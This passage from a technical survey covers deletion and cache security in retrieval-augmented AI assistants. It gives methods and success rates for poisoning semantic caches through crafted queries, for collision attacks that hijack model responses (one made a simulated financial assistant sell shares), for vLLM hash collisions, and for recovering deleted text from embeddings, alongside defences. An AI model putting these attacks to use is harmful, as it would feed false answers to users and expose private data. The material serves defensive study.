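Deletion still tends to take more work than insertion. Wu and colleagues measured both on ten million image embeddings. Wolverine works on HNSW, while the other two methods use Vamana, a single-layer graph.

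| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 0.022 ms | 0.048 ms |
| IP-Vamana | 0.072 ms | 0.217 ms |
| FreshVamana (Singh and colleagues) | 0.072 ms | 1.009 ms |

The faster methods also miss many of the links they need to repair. On another set of a million vectors, Wolverine found on average 42% of the links pointing to a deleted node, and IP-Vamana found 66%.

In MERIT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, each link carries the version number of the node it points to. Deleting a node raises its number by one, so all the old links to it stop working, wherever they are stored. MERIT therefore doesn't try to find every link, and it reconnects the neighbours it can find quickly. After half of one million image embeddings were deleted, recall was 97.2% with MERIT and 89.0% with Wolverine.

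Operators must also decide how often to repair the index. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) describes a common rule of thumb, which is to rebuild after every X% of changes. The first version claimed it was better to wait until a test showed recall falling. The current version withdraws that claim because the advantage came from a mistake in calculating the baseline.

These studies mainly measure speed and search quality, but compaction also determines how long a deleted embedding stays in the index. Suppose a company wiki has 100,000 passages, deletes ten a week, and compacts its index once 1% have been deleted. A planted page's embedding could stay in the index for almost two years after the page is deleted. Some HNSW software reuses the places of deleted passages for new ones, as *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes. This could remove the embedding sooner,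 but nobody can predict when its place will be reused.

### Deleted records in three systems

Chakraborttii and colleagues tested two databases, ChromaDB and Weaviate, and FAISS, a software library for vector search. They loaded embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, into every system and chose 500 for deletion. The strength of the evidence differs between the three:

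| System | What happened | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Queries no longer returned the records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file | Direct recovery after soft deletion |
| FAISS | The HNSW index rejected the deletion command, and all 5,000 embeddings were readable | Direct recovery, but no deletion had taken place |
| Weaviate | Queries no longer returned the records, and disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB | Survival inferred from disk growth |

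In ChromaDB, the recovered embeddings were almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. The FAISS result mainly concerns applications that keep their own list of deleted records. These applications may hide a record from users, but the index has no way to remove it.

For Weaviate, Chakraborttii and colleagues couldn't read the storage format, so they relied on the change in disk use, which is weak evidence. Each embedding has 768 four-byte numbers, so 500 embeddings occupy only about 1.5 MB. The database could have removed all 500 and still grown by 2.9 MB if it had written 4.4 MB of other data, such as a log of the deletions. It could also have removed them in a later clean-up.

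This attack requires read access to the storage files, which could come from a dishonest administrator, a badly configured cloud folder or a stolen backup. Someone who can only question the assistant can't use it. An attacker who has the files may not need to turn embeddings into text for live documents, because retrieval systems also store the text of their passages. The technique is most useful when the system has erased the text but left the embedding in storage.

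### Turning embeddings back into text

Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, an existing tool that reconstructs text from its embedding. It starts with a guess, computes its embedding, and changes the wording to bring that embedding closer to the target. It repeats this several times, although in this study the first correction produced almost all of the improvement. At 31 milliseconds per record, one graphics processor could process a million records in less than nine hours.

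They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. In its usual form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2c / (a + b)

where c is the length of that series and a and b are the lengths of the two texts. "The meal limit is 400 euros" and "The limit for meals is 40 euros" share the series "the", "limit", "is", "euros", so they score 8/13, or 0.62, despite giving different amounts.

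The 500 deleted Wikipedia records scored 0.207 on average, which is low but nearly three times the baseline of about 0.073. Chakraborttii and colleagues measured that baseline in another test by adding so much random noise to the embeddings that they no longer resembled the originals. Vec2Text still produced fluent text from them, which presumably scored above zero because any two English texts share some common words.

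Names and places are a better measure of privacy harm. In 98 biographies of living people, the tool recovered 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places and 6.2% of organisations. It may have guessed some of the places correctly by chance, since biographies often mention large countries.

Two checks suggest that guessing doesn't explain all the recovered details. Chakraborttii and colleagues selected 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and Vec2Text recovered at least one of those names or places from nine of the records. They also ran Vec2Text on 200 random vectors, and 42% of the resulting texts contained a person's name, but none contained the surname of anyone in the test data.

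From 1,000 invented medical records, the tool recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. From 100 records of real intensive-care patients, it recovered almost nothing, with ROUGE-L scores between 0.005 and 0.009.

Liu and colleagues caution that the low score reflects the weakness of the attack rather than a strong defence. The embeddings were still in the index, but the tool had been trained on ordinary prose and couldn't handle clinical shorthand. After further training on medical text, the score rose to 0.077. A different method of choosing words raised it to 0.232, but only on a subset of the records.

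The evidence from Chakraborttii and colleagues doesn't support another claim they make, that an attacker doesn't need to know which model produced the embeddings. They used three other models to measure how similar texts already reconstructed by Vec2Text were to the originals. The ROUGE-L score was 0.190 each time, but this doesn't show whether the attack works on embeddings from other models. When they ran Vec2Text on OpenAI embeddings, which didn't match its design, it scored only 0.020.

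Compression offers limited protection. Storing each number in one byte instead of four lowered the score from 0.207 to 0.193, and keeping only one bit per number lowered it to 0.123.

### Deletion by discarding a key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose making the old embeddings unreadable with encryption. They call the method epoch key rotation, and it has four steps:

1. The system creates a secret 256-bit key for each user and keeps it apart from the index.
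2. When the user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's embeddings with the key.
3. It destroys the key and creates a new one for anything the user adds later.
4. It signs a record with the user's identity, the numbers of the old and new keys, and the time.

Encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and encrypting 5,000 took 25 milliseconds. The signature added about 3 milliseconds. Vec2Text then recovered nothing, because the encrypted embeddings were indistinguishable from random numbers. But the encrypted embeddings stayed in the graph, and recall for the ten nearest neighbours fell to 90.4%, so the index still needed repair or a rebuild.

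The method fails if the key survives. SQLite, a common database for small amounts of data, normally marks the space used by deleted data as free without erasing the contents. An attacker who reads the database file may therefore find the old key and decrypt the embeddings. Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated security hardware or overwriting them before freeing the space. A backup of the key store also preserves the key.

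The signed record can't rule this out, because it shows only that the operator reported a key change at a certain time and doesn't show whether every copy of the key was deleted.

A more basic limitation is that the steps above encrypt the embeddings only when somebody asks for deletion, so earlier backups contain them in readable form. Encrypting data at that point and destroying the key gives little more protection against later attackers than overwriting the data with zeros. Destroying the key is more useful when the system encrypts data from the start, because it then makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

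Chakraborttii and colleagues report a text-recovery score of 0.207 for rebuilding the index and 0.000 for key rotation. These scores are not directly comparable, because the first is for an attacker who copied the index before the rebuild, while the second excludes copies made before the rotation. The next table uses the same assumptions for each method.

| Method | Attacker copied the index earlier | Attacker arrives later |
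|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and destroy the old file | Readable | Gone |
| Encrypt at deletion, then destroy the key | Readable | Unreadable |
| Encrypt from the start, then destroy the key | Unreadable, unless the attacker also copied the key or a decrypted version | Unreadable |

Encrypting embeddings from the start has drawbacks that these experiments didn't measure. Search has to compare embeddings, so the system must either decrypt them in memory or use a form of encryption that allows comparisons. Per-user keys also suit personal accounts better than a wiki, because to delete one planted page, the operator would need a separate key for that page or would have to re-encrypt its author's other pages.

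### Ghost Echoes

*Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, August 2026), which Chakraborttii also co-authored, claims that a deleted record can keep influencing search results even if nobody reads the storage files. This is plausible because a record changes the links around it when it enters an HNSW graph, and deleting it doesn't necessarily restore them.

Ghost Vectors defines deletion as complete only if search results after a record is removed are indistinguishable from those of an index that never contained it. Its experiments do not measure whether deletion meets this standard.

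For each of 18 invented personal records, the researchers wrote a query that returned that record first, and they ran each test with three random settings. They measured drift as the distance between the average embedding of the top five results before deletion and the average after it. Median drift was 0.1522 when they deleted the top-ranked record and 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the top-ranked record produced more drift in 53 of the 54 pairs.

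Some drift has to follow from correct deletion. If record x leaves the top k, record y takes the free place and the other results stay the same, then

drift = ‖x − y‖ / k

The paper gives an example with three results, (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1), which average (0.800, 0.233). After the system deletes the first, (0.5, 0.6) takes its place and the average becomes (0.667, 0.367). Mukkuzhi and colleagues give this drift as 0.188 and attribute it to distorted paths that the deleted record left in the graph.

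But an index built without (0.9, 0.2) could return the same three vectors as the index after deletion. The distance between the two sets of results would then be zero, so the deletion would be complete by the paper's own definition. The example shows only that the results changed when a record disappeared from them, which is also what the administrator wants after deleting the 400-euro page.

The same formula can account for the main result. The embeddings all had length 1, so a drift of 0.1522 with five results means that the old and new records were 5 × 0.1522 = 0.761 apart. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.761²/2, or 0.71. It seems ordinary for a replacement to be that similar to the deleted record in a collection of short personal records written in the same style.

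Mukkuzhi and colleagues then rebuilt the index without the deleted records, and the median drift was still 0.1522. They argue that a rebuild can't restore the graph that would have existed if the deleted record had never been inserted. But a graph built only from the remaining records is such a graph. Its random layers and order of insertion may differ, but not because of the deleted record. Rebuilding replaces the links, so it should have changed the drift if damaged links had caused it. The unchanged drift is consistent with the missing record being the cause.

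Another experiment has a similar problem. Mukkuzhi and colleagues added 2,500 new records close to a deleted one and found that the search no longer returned any of the original results. They blamed the damaged graph, but an exact search could also have dropped those results if the new records were closer to the query.

Deleting a record from outside the top five shouldn't change an exact search at all, yet the median drift was 0.0412. This could be a real effect of the graph or a result of how the database searches. The paper also proposes a repair that restores the old links, and reports that it reduced drift from 0.1522 to 0.0012. By the formula, a drift that small would require the replacement to be almost identical to the deleted record, which seems unlikely unless this test used a different baseline.

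The decisive comparison is between an index that once contained the record and one that never did. Mukkuzhi and colleagues say that nobody can observe the second index in a deployed system, but they ran their main tests on their own copy of ChromaDB with 500 records, so they could have built it. Both indexes should contain the same remaining records, inserted in the same order and assigned to the same layers. The researchers would then put the same queries to both and measure

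D = ‖μ_deleted − μ_never‖

where μ_deleted and μ_never are the average embeddings of the top results from each index. They would also need several indexes that never contained the record, built with different random layers, to see how much those differ from one another. Only a larger difference between the two kinds of index would be evidence of a ghost.

Such an effect may exist. Singh and colleagues found that repeated deletions can damage a graph enough to lower recall, but lower recall doesn't by itself reveal what a deleted record contained. To measure drift, an attacker also needs the results from before the deletion, which included the record.

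### Stopping retrieval and destroying data

A poisoned passage must stop being retrieved, and soft deletion can achieve this. Before measuring drift, Mukkuzhi and colleagues ran 270 deletion tests on five systems, and no deleted record appeared in the first 40 results. They waited at least two to five seconds before checking the cloud services. An administrator can similarly check the planted page by asking about the meal limit in several wordings and looking at the retrieved passages. The check should cover every passage from the page and confirm that the handbook now appears.

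Private data must no longer exist anywhere in the system, and a search can't confirm that it's gone. Where the law requires a company to erase a person's data, an embedding that reveals the person's name may still be a problem even if no query returns it. The operator has to compact or rebuild the index, destroy the old file, and then inspect the new one. The operator also has to delete any copies outside the index separately.

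Rebuilding a smaller index may be less of a burden than the figures for huge indexes suggest. The speed ratios that Chakraborttii and colleagues report imply that rebuilding an index of 100,000 records took about half a minute to three minutes. A company with a wiki of that size could rebuild its index every night, so a deleted embedding would remain in the live index for a day at most.

The two aims can also conflict over the same document. After a poisoning attack, the company may want to keep a copy of the planted page outside the index while it finds out who wrote the page and what else that account changed. If the page also contains a colleague's medical details, the investigators would need to remove those from their copy.

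## Semantic cache poisoning: stored answers served to other users

Rebuilding the index removes the planted page's embedding, but a semantic cache may still hold the 400-euro answer. In semantic cache poisoning, an attacker plants no document and instead asks a question that leads the model to write a false answer. The cache later gives that answer to people who ask something similar.

### How a semantic cache works

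Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, a paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026, describe how GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, handles a question:

1. It computes the question's embedding.
2. It finds the stored questions with the most similar embeddings (five in their tests).
3. A second, more accurate model scores each of these against the new question.
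4. If the best score reaches a threshold τ, which is 0.8 by default, the cache returns the answer stored with that question. The language model doesn't run.
5. Otherwise, the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question with its answer.

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud offer a simpler version that uses the same embedding model for both comparisons. One person rarely asks the same thing twice, so a semantic cache saves money mainly when many users share it.

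Suppose the handbook sets a meal limit for each city, 40 euros in Prague and 65 euros in Paris, and the cache already holds a question about Prague. The embeddings in this table are invented.

| Question | Embedding | Similarity to the stored question |
|---|---|---|
| "Meal limit in Prague" (stored) | (4, 2, 1) | 1 |
| "Meal limit in Paris" | (4, 1, 2) | 0.95 |
| "How much can I spend on food in Prague?" | (3, 3, 0) | 0.93 |

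With the default threshold, the employee in Paris receives the answer for Prague, 40 euros. Raising τ to 0.94 makes things worse, because the cache then rejects the reworded Prague question and still accepts the Paris one. No threshold lets the cache accept the right match and reject the wrong one when the wrong one scores higher.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, measured how often a semantic cache returns the wrong answer without an attacker. They replayed 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. According to their test set's labels, 84.2% of the hits returned an answer that belonged to a different request. The figure depends on how finely those labels divide the prompts, but it suggests that 0.90 is far too low for such varied traffic.

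### Poisoned answers on three public clouds

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested deliberate poisoning in applications they set up themselves on AWS, Azure and Alibaba Cloud, so no real customers received false answers. They filled each cache with 1,000 ordinary questions from three public question sets, chose a target question at random, and tried to make the cache return a false answer to it. They repeated each test 500 times. The simulated attacker could only send questions and read the replies, as any user can.

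The attack succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba Cloud. A language model judged whether each reply matched the attacker's answer, and it agreed with human judges in 148 of 150 cases. In a separate test on GPTCache, 95.7% of reworded versions of the target question also returned the false answer.

Raising the similarity threshold τ gave little protection. Attack success on GPTCache stayed roughly level until τ passed 0.95, and at that point the cache also misses many harmless rewordings.

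Alibaba Cloud deletes each stored answer after ten seconds by default, and the researchers used the same limit on the other two clouds, which set no default. An attacker would therefore have to keep renewing the false answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that this would take about 8,600 requests a day on Alibaba Cloud and cost roughly 90 cents. On a busy service, other users' questions might reach the cache before the attacker's, so the false answer would appear only some of the time.

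Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation. AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared.

The paper also tests three existing defences, all of which examine the attacker's question before the cache stores it. It scores them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

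The results below are for an attacker who doesn't know the cache's settings. The ranges cover three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag questions with high perplexity | 100% | 0.37 |
| Reword each question before the model answers it | 6–95% | 0.53 |
| Majority vote of three instruction detectors | 0–95% | 0.50 |

The perplexity filter caught everything only because it flagged so much, and about 78% of its flags were wrong. The three detectors, including InjecGuard and ProtectAI v2, caught 95% of the questions that contained an explicit instruction, but at most 34% of those that didn't.

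Wu, Wang and colleagues' own countermeasure computes the perplexity of the stored answer given the new question and rejects the cache hit if the answer is too improbable. For example, "Mount Fuji" is an improbable answer to a question asking for the highest mountain in the world. This check reached an F1 of 0.87, with precision between 0.82 and 0.93.

A false alarm does less harm here than when a detector drops a passage, because the system generates a new answer. But a model must compute the perplexity for every cache hit, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes. The check also works poorly on open-ended questions, such as which virtual reality headset is best, because many answers are plausible. It would probably miss the mistake about Paris too, since 40 euros is an ordinary meal limit.

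*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the countermeasure against attacks designed to read fluently. Between 41% and 72% of the poisoned entries still reached the victim, compared with 80% to 97% without a defence.

### Why tolerance for wording helps attackers

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the weakness follows from the cache's purpose. They compare the cache's embeddings with the output of a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short key. With a secure hash function, changing a single letter of the text changes the key completely. This makes it very hard to find a collision, meaning two texts with the same key.

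A semantic cache must give two wordings of the same question nearly the same key. The more variation in wording it tolerates, the easier it is for an attacker to find a different question that the cache will accept as a match.

The paper supports this argument with a lower limit on wrong hits. Let h be the share of queries that the cache answers, and c the share for which the stored answer would be right. Then:

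share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − c / h

If stored answers would be right for 30% of queries (c) and the cache answers 40% (h), at least a quarter of its hits are wrong. The formula shows that a cache that matches queries too loosely makes mistakes, but it doesn't account for attackers, and it gives no useful minimum error rate when h is below c. The evidence that attackers can exploit a well-tuned cache comes from the experiments.

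Zhang, Liu and colleagues took 50 harmless questions and tried to make each one collide with a cache entry containing a malicious instruction. On average, 86% of the questions hit the planted entry. The paper calls this response hijacking, but the returned answer showed the malicious behaviour in only 81% of cases with GPTCache and 83% with a second kind of cache, because the model had sometimes refused the instruction when the attacker first sent it. Hit rates on commercial services were 80.6% for AWS and 88.3% for Azure.

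The attacker didn't need to know which embedding model the cache used. Collisions prepared for one model worked on another 50% to 87% of the time, depending on how similar the two models were. In a demonstration with a simulated financial assistant, a user who asked about market news received a stored response that placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

One possible defence adds a secret string to every question before computing its embedding, so that an attacker can't reproduce the cache's keys. It lowered the hit rate by at most 21 points. Lowering it much further would also make the cache miss harmless rewordings that it is supposed to recognise.

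### LaCache: comparing the start of a new answer

LaCache checks whether the model would still begin its answer in the same way. When it stores an answer, it also keeps a key for the first 20 tokens. If a later question matches the stored one, the model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and LaCache compares the two beginnings. It returns the stored answer only if

sim(x, x′) ≥ τ_c  and  sim(f₂₀(x), f₂₀(x′)) ≥ τ_a

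where x is the new question, x′ the stored one, f₂₀ the first 20 tokens of the answer, and τ_c and τ_a the two thresholds. If the second test fails, the system writes a complete new answer and can often reuse the tokens it has already generated.

The attacker fully controls their own question but has much less control over what the model will write for the victim. Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache catches an attack with high probability if the false answer differs enough in meaning from the genuine one and if the difference already shows in the first 20 tokens. In their tests of one attack, more than 95% of the answers met the first condition.

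With the default models, the share of poisoned entries that reached the victim fell from 80–97% to 0–14%, depending on the attack. The cache also lost some legitimate hits, as the share of harmless rewordings it recognised fell from 100% to 93%, or from 95% to 85% with a smaller embedding model.

The check took 108.5 milliseconds per question. Using a smaller model to write the 20 tokens cut this to 68.6 milliseconds, and an even smaller one cut it to 50.0. Liang and colleagues estimate that with the check, the cache still saves 73% to 97% as much computing time as it would without it.

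An attacker who knew about LaCache got four of 200 poisoned entries past both tests. Attacks that put the false content after the first 20 tokens succeeded more often, in 17.0% of attempts. But in 29 of those 34 successes, the genuine answer came first and the false content often contradicted it, so a careful reader might notice that something was wrong.

Small factual differences are a bigger problem for the company assistant. "The meal limit in Paris is 40 euros" and "The meal limit in Paris is 65 euros" share almost all their words, so their embeddings are probably close enough to pass. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover false answers that stay close in meaning to the true one.

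The experiments also used models that answered without retrieval. In a RAG system, the model would need the retrieved passages to write a useful beginning to its answer, so the system would have to run retrieval on every cache hit. If the planted page is still in the collection, the new answer may also give 400 euros, and LaCache would find that it agrees with the cached answer.

### Testing whether the stored answer fits

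Zhang, Yao and colleagues define a valid hit as one whose stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. Asking a language model to judge this each time is slow, so their method, published in September 2026, looks for indirect signs that the answer doesn't fit.

They found that poisoned questions in the attacks they studied have two parts. One part is a rewording of the target question, which makes the cache accept the match. The other is extra text that leads the model to the false answer. Deleting the extra text should therefore make the stored question more similar to the victim's. The method tries many deletions and measures the largest increase, called the Deletion Gain:

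DG(k, q) = max over s of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

Here k is the stored question, q is the new one, s is a shortened version of k, and E is the embedding model. If k is a harmless rewording of q, deleting part of k usually lowers its similarity to q, so its Deletion Gain is near or below zero.

Harmless extra text causes false alarms. If the stored question is "What is the meal limit in Prague? Please answer briefly", deleting the second sentence brings it closer to a new question that lacks the request. The method therefore also runs an Answer Check, which tests whether the deleted text helped determine the stored answer. This check gives a warning if the deletion makes the question noticeably less similar to the answer, or if a deleted word appears in the answer but not in the new question. The method rejects a hit only when both tests give a warning. "Please answer briefly" shares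 no words with the answer "40 euros", so the cache can still return it.

Without the Answer Check, the method wrongly rejected 47.7% to 94.3% of harmless questions with instructions of this kind, and with it, 5.7% to 12.9%.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared their method with others after adjusting each to reject about 5% of harmless hits. The table gives the share of poisoned entries each method blocked. The first attack is their own and uses fluent rewordings, the second comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues, and the third is the collision attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

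| Method | Fluent rewordings | NDSS attack | Collisions | Time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
| Secret string | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.021 ms |

Nearly everything stops the collisions, even a slightly higher threshold, so they are a poor test of a defence. LaCache does much worse on the other two attacks than in its own evaluation. The false answers here were often short factual errors, which can be worded much like the correct answer, whereas Liang and colleagues also used refusals, advertisements and other replies that differ more from it. The time for LaCache comes from its own paper and doesn't include the later improvements.

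The new method is fast because it computes the embeddings of the shortened questions in advance. In GPTCache it added 0.021 to 0.115 milliseconds per hit and 11 to 104 kilobytes of storage per stored question. When the researchers replayed one series of questions, the method removed every poisoned hit, and the share of questions answered from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%. The strongest attacker who knew about the method still succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the defence.

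It is much less useful against ordinary mistakes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report how many hits it rejected on three collections of real prompts and how many of those were valid. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Prompts | Wrong hits without the check | Valid hits rejected | Wrong hits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 84.2% | 5.3% | About 35% |
| Search queries | 85.8% | 5.0% | About 3% |
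| Classification tasks | 46.7% | 5.9% | About 9% |

On LMArena, more than three quarters of the answers the cache still returned were wrong. On search queries, the method rejected valid hits slightly more often than wrong ones. An operator would still need a stricter threshold or another check for these cases.

For the question about Paris, deleting "in Prague" might bring the stored question closer to the new one. If it does, and the stored answer also names Prague, the method would reject that answer. If the stored answer is only "40 euros", the repeated-word test finds nothing.

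The method also assumes that the model answers every plain rewording of a question correctly, which is not true when a planted page misleads the model. If an employee asks "What is the meal limit?" and the page leads the model to reply "400 euros", the stored question contains no extra text to delete, and every later hit looks valid even though the answer is false.

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, from the same NDSS conference, Wu, Ying and colleagues poisoned the cache of a simulated customer service system and had a small language model review each hit. The average share of customer questions that hit a poisoned entry fell from 66% to 27%. The review added 0.2 to 3 seconds, which could cancel much of the time the cache saves. GPTCache has since added this kind of review as an option.

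### Separate caches for users, permissions and collections

An operator can also limit who receives a stored answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe a cache that attaches a user's identifier u to every entry, so that a hit requires

uᵢ = u  and  sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

where kᵢ is a stored question's embedding and uᵢ is its owner. An attacker's entries can then reach only the attacker. This stops poisoning between users completely, but it removes most of the reason for having a cache. The paper gives no figure for the lost reuse, but a simple example shows how large it could be. Suppose 200 employees each ask about the meal limit once, and the cache recognises all their wordings.

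| Arrangement | Answers generated | Answers reused |
|---|---|---|
| One cache for the company | 1 | 199 |
| One cache for each of ten permission groups | 10 | 190 |
| One cache for each employee | 200 | 0 |

Separating the cache by permission loses only nine of the 199 reused answers in this example, and it also prevents the cache from exposing restricted information. If a manager asks about salaries and the assistant answers from a restricted document, a shared cache could give the same answer to an employee who isn't allowed to open that document. The cache key therefore needs to include the user's permissions, or the system needs to check them before returning an answer. An attacker can still poison the cache for their own permission group, which may include most of the company.

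When a cache is split by permissions, the amount of reuse depends on how much permissions vary between users. If almost every employee has access to a unique combination of folders, a cache for each combination is hardly better than one for each person. The operator could recover some reuse by considering only the permissions for documents that contributed to the answer, but the system would have to record those documents.

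A third option is to keep a separate cache for each document collection. Answers from the official handbook would then never mix with answers from the wiki, and after an attack on the wiki, the administrator could empty the wiki's cache without losing the others. However, the system would have to know which collection to use before looking for a stored answer, and questions that need both collections would require another cache.

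None of these arrangements stops a planted page that everyone can retrieve. If each employee has a separate cache, the page can put "400 euros" into 200 caches, and the administrator then has to clear 200 copies instead of one.

### Prefix caches

Prefix caches avoid the confusion between Paris and Prague because they reuse computation only for identical text. The server vLLM, for example, divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and computes a key for each block from its tokens and the previous block's key. Two prompts share stored results until the first block that differs. The model computes the rest and generates a new answer for every request.

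This is safe only if different texts have different keys. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that vLLM and several other programs used fast hash functions that weren't designed to resist deliberate collisions. In a test on vLLM, they found two blocks with the same key in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of about five cents. The server then reused the computation for the wrong text every time, so the model behaved as if it had received different instructions.

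vLLM had a related fault in its handling of images. It computed the cache key from an image's pixels but left out its dimensions, so a normal photograph and a distorted version of it could have the same key. In one demonstration, a content filter approved a picture it should have rejected, because it reused the result for the distorted version.

These faults have straightforward remedies, unlike fuzzy matching:

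- A secret random number in the hash calculation prevents an attacker from preparing collisions in advance. vLLM and AIBrix, another server program, added this.
- A secure hash function makes collisions practically impossible to find. vLLM added SHA-256 as an option, which takes 100 to 200 nanoseconds more per token, or at most 0.4 milliseconds for a prompt of 2,000 tokens.
- Including an image's dimensions in the key separates the two photographs. vLLM adopted this as well.

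Operators should check that their version includes these changes and that the optional ones are switched on. Wu, Ying and colleagues also recommend including each tenant's identifier in the cache key when several tenants share a server.

Once someone deletes the planted page, a working prefix cache doesn't cause later answers to repeat the 400-euro claim. The retriever no longer puts that passage into new prompts, so they don't match its stored computation. The computation may remain in memory for a while, which is a concern for private data but doesn't affect the next employee's answer.

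### Answers that outlast their documents

The semantic cache is different because it stores the finished answer. Suppose the system caches the false answer "400 euros" after an employee's question at 9:00, and the administrator deletes the planted page at 9:30. A second employee who asks the same question at 10:00 still receives the false answer.

How long the cache keeps serving the false answer depends on which entries it removes first. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default. If it removes the oldest first and the assistant adds 100 new entries a day, the false answer lasts ten days. If it removes the least recently used first, each employee who receives the false answer delays its removal, and a popular question could keep it in the cache indefinitely.

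A time limit is more predictable. With Alibaba Cloud's ten-second limit, the false answer would expire long before the second employee asked, and an attacker could not use the deleted page to renew it. But an office assistant that receives 200 questions in an eight-hour day gets one every 144 seconds on average, so a ten-second cache would almost never have an answer ready. A one-day limit would save much more work but could leave the false answer in use for almost a day after the deletion.

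Defences that work on passages can't correct the stored answer, because a cache hit normally skips retrieval. RobustRAG has no passages to answer from separately, ReliabilityRAG has no contradictions to count, and AlignSentinel has no retrieved text to classify. Zhang, Yao and colleagues consider cache poisoning more serious than retrieval poisoning because a model may reject a poisoned passage, while a cache sends the stored answer straight to the user.

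Passage defences can still keep a wrong answer out of the cache if they are in place before the assistant generates it. If RobustRAG makes the assistant answer "40 euros" at 9:00, the cache stores the correct figure. But if an operator installs RobustRAG at 9:30, the employee at 10:00 still gets the wrong answer cached at 9:00. RobustRAG may also fail against an attacker who poisons the cache through a question, since the retrieved passages can all be free of planted text in that case.

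Some systems retrieve passages first and use the question and passages together as the cache key. This would let a passage defence run before the cache lookup, but it loses the time saved by skipping retrieval. Including the passages can also make false matches more likely. When Wu, Ying and colleagues added three retrieved dialogues to each question, the average similarity between malicious and genuine queries rose from about 0.77 to 0.83, probably because the queries often shared the same dialogues. After the administrator deletes the planted page, the new key would contain a different passage, but the rest of its text could still be similar enough to return the old answer, so the administrator has to clear the stored answer as well as the page.

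## Private repositories in Bing's cache: carrying a deletion through every copy

The company in the meal-limit example runs the wiki, the index and the cache, so its administrator can remove the planted page from all three. Deletion is harder once another company has made a copy. In 2024, the Israeli security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could return the contents of one of Lasso's own private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) attributes the leak to copies held by Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

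### Copies that outlasted the originals

Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake, then set it back to private. Its GitHub address now led to a "page not found" error, but Bing had indexed the pages while they were public and kept copies in its cache. ChatGPT, which used Bing for web searches, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents, while Copilot returned actual data from it.

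Lasso then searched for other cases. It listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which no longer opened on GitHub, and looked in Bing's cache for their pages. It extracted 20,580 repositories and counted 16,290 affected organisations. The pages contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) describes these as repositories with data accessible through Copilot. However, the count comes from Bing's cache, and Lasso describes retrieving only two repositories through Copilot. Presumably, a repository could be counted even if Bing had kept only a few of its pages. Amazon denied that the problem affected it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research.

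Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity" and called the caching behaviour "acceptable", but restricted the cache. TechCrunch reports that Bing's results stopped linking to cached pages in December, while a Lasso press release (2025) dates the restriction on public access to January.

The restriction stopped people from opening the cached pages but didn't stop Copilot from using them. On 14 January 2025, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that had held a tool for making harmful images with Microsoft's AI service. Microsoft had sued the tool's makers, and the repository was gone from GitHub, but Copilot still returned code from it.

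Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys. They would have needed to do this even if Microsoft had emptied the cache at once, because somebody might already have copied the keys.

### Deleting the 400-euro page

A company can avoid Microsoft's partial fix in its own assistant by treating deletion as a procedure with several steps. For the planted page, they are:

1. Block the page at query time, so that no new answer uses it while the slower steps run.
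2. Look up everything the system has derived from the page in the lineage record.
3. Delete the page's passages and embeddings from the index.
4. Clear the cached answers, prefix-cache entries and summaries derived from it.
5. Stop the import process from bringing the page back.
6. Test the result with queries.
7. Let old backups expire, and repeat the deletion if anyone restores one.

The block has to cover every system that can return the page's content. If the retriever checks the list of blocked pages but the semantic cache doesn't, the employee who asks at 10:00 still gets the cached answer, "400 euros".

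Step 5 matters because many companies copy documents between databases every night. If the archive has its own copy of the planted page, the next import can put it back in the index. The importer therefore needs a list of deleted pages, with each page's identifier and a hash of its text. A hash matches only exact copies, so the administrator should also search the whole collection for the planted claim.

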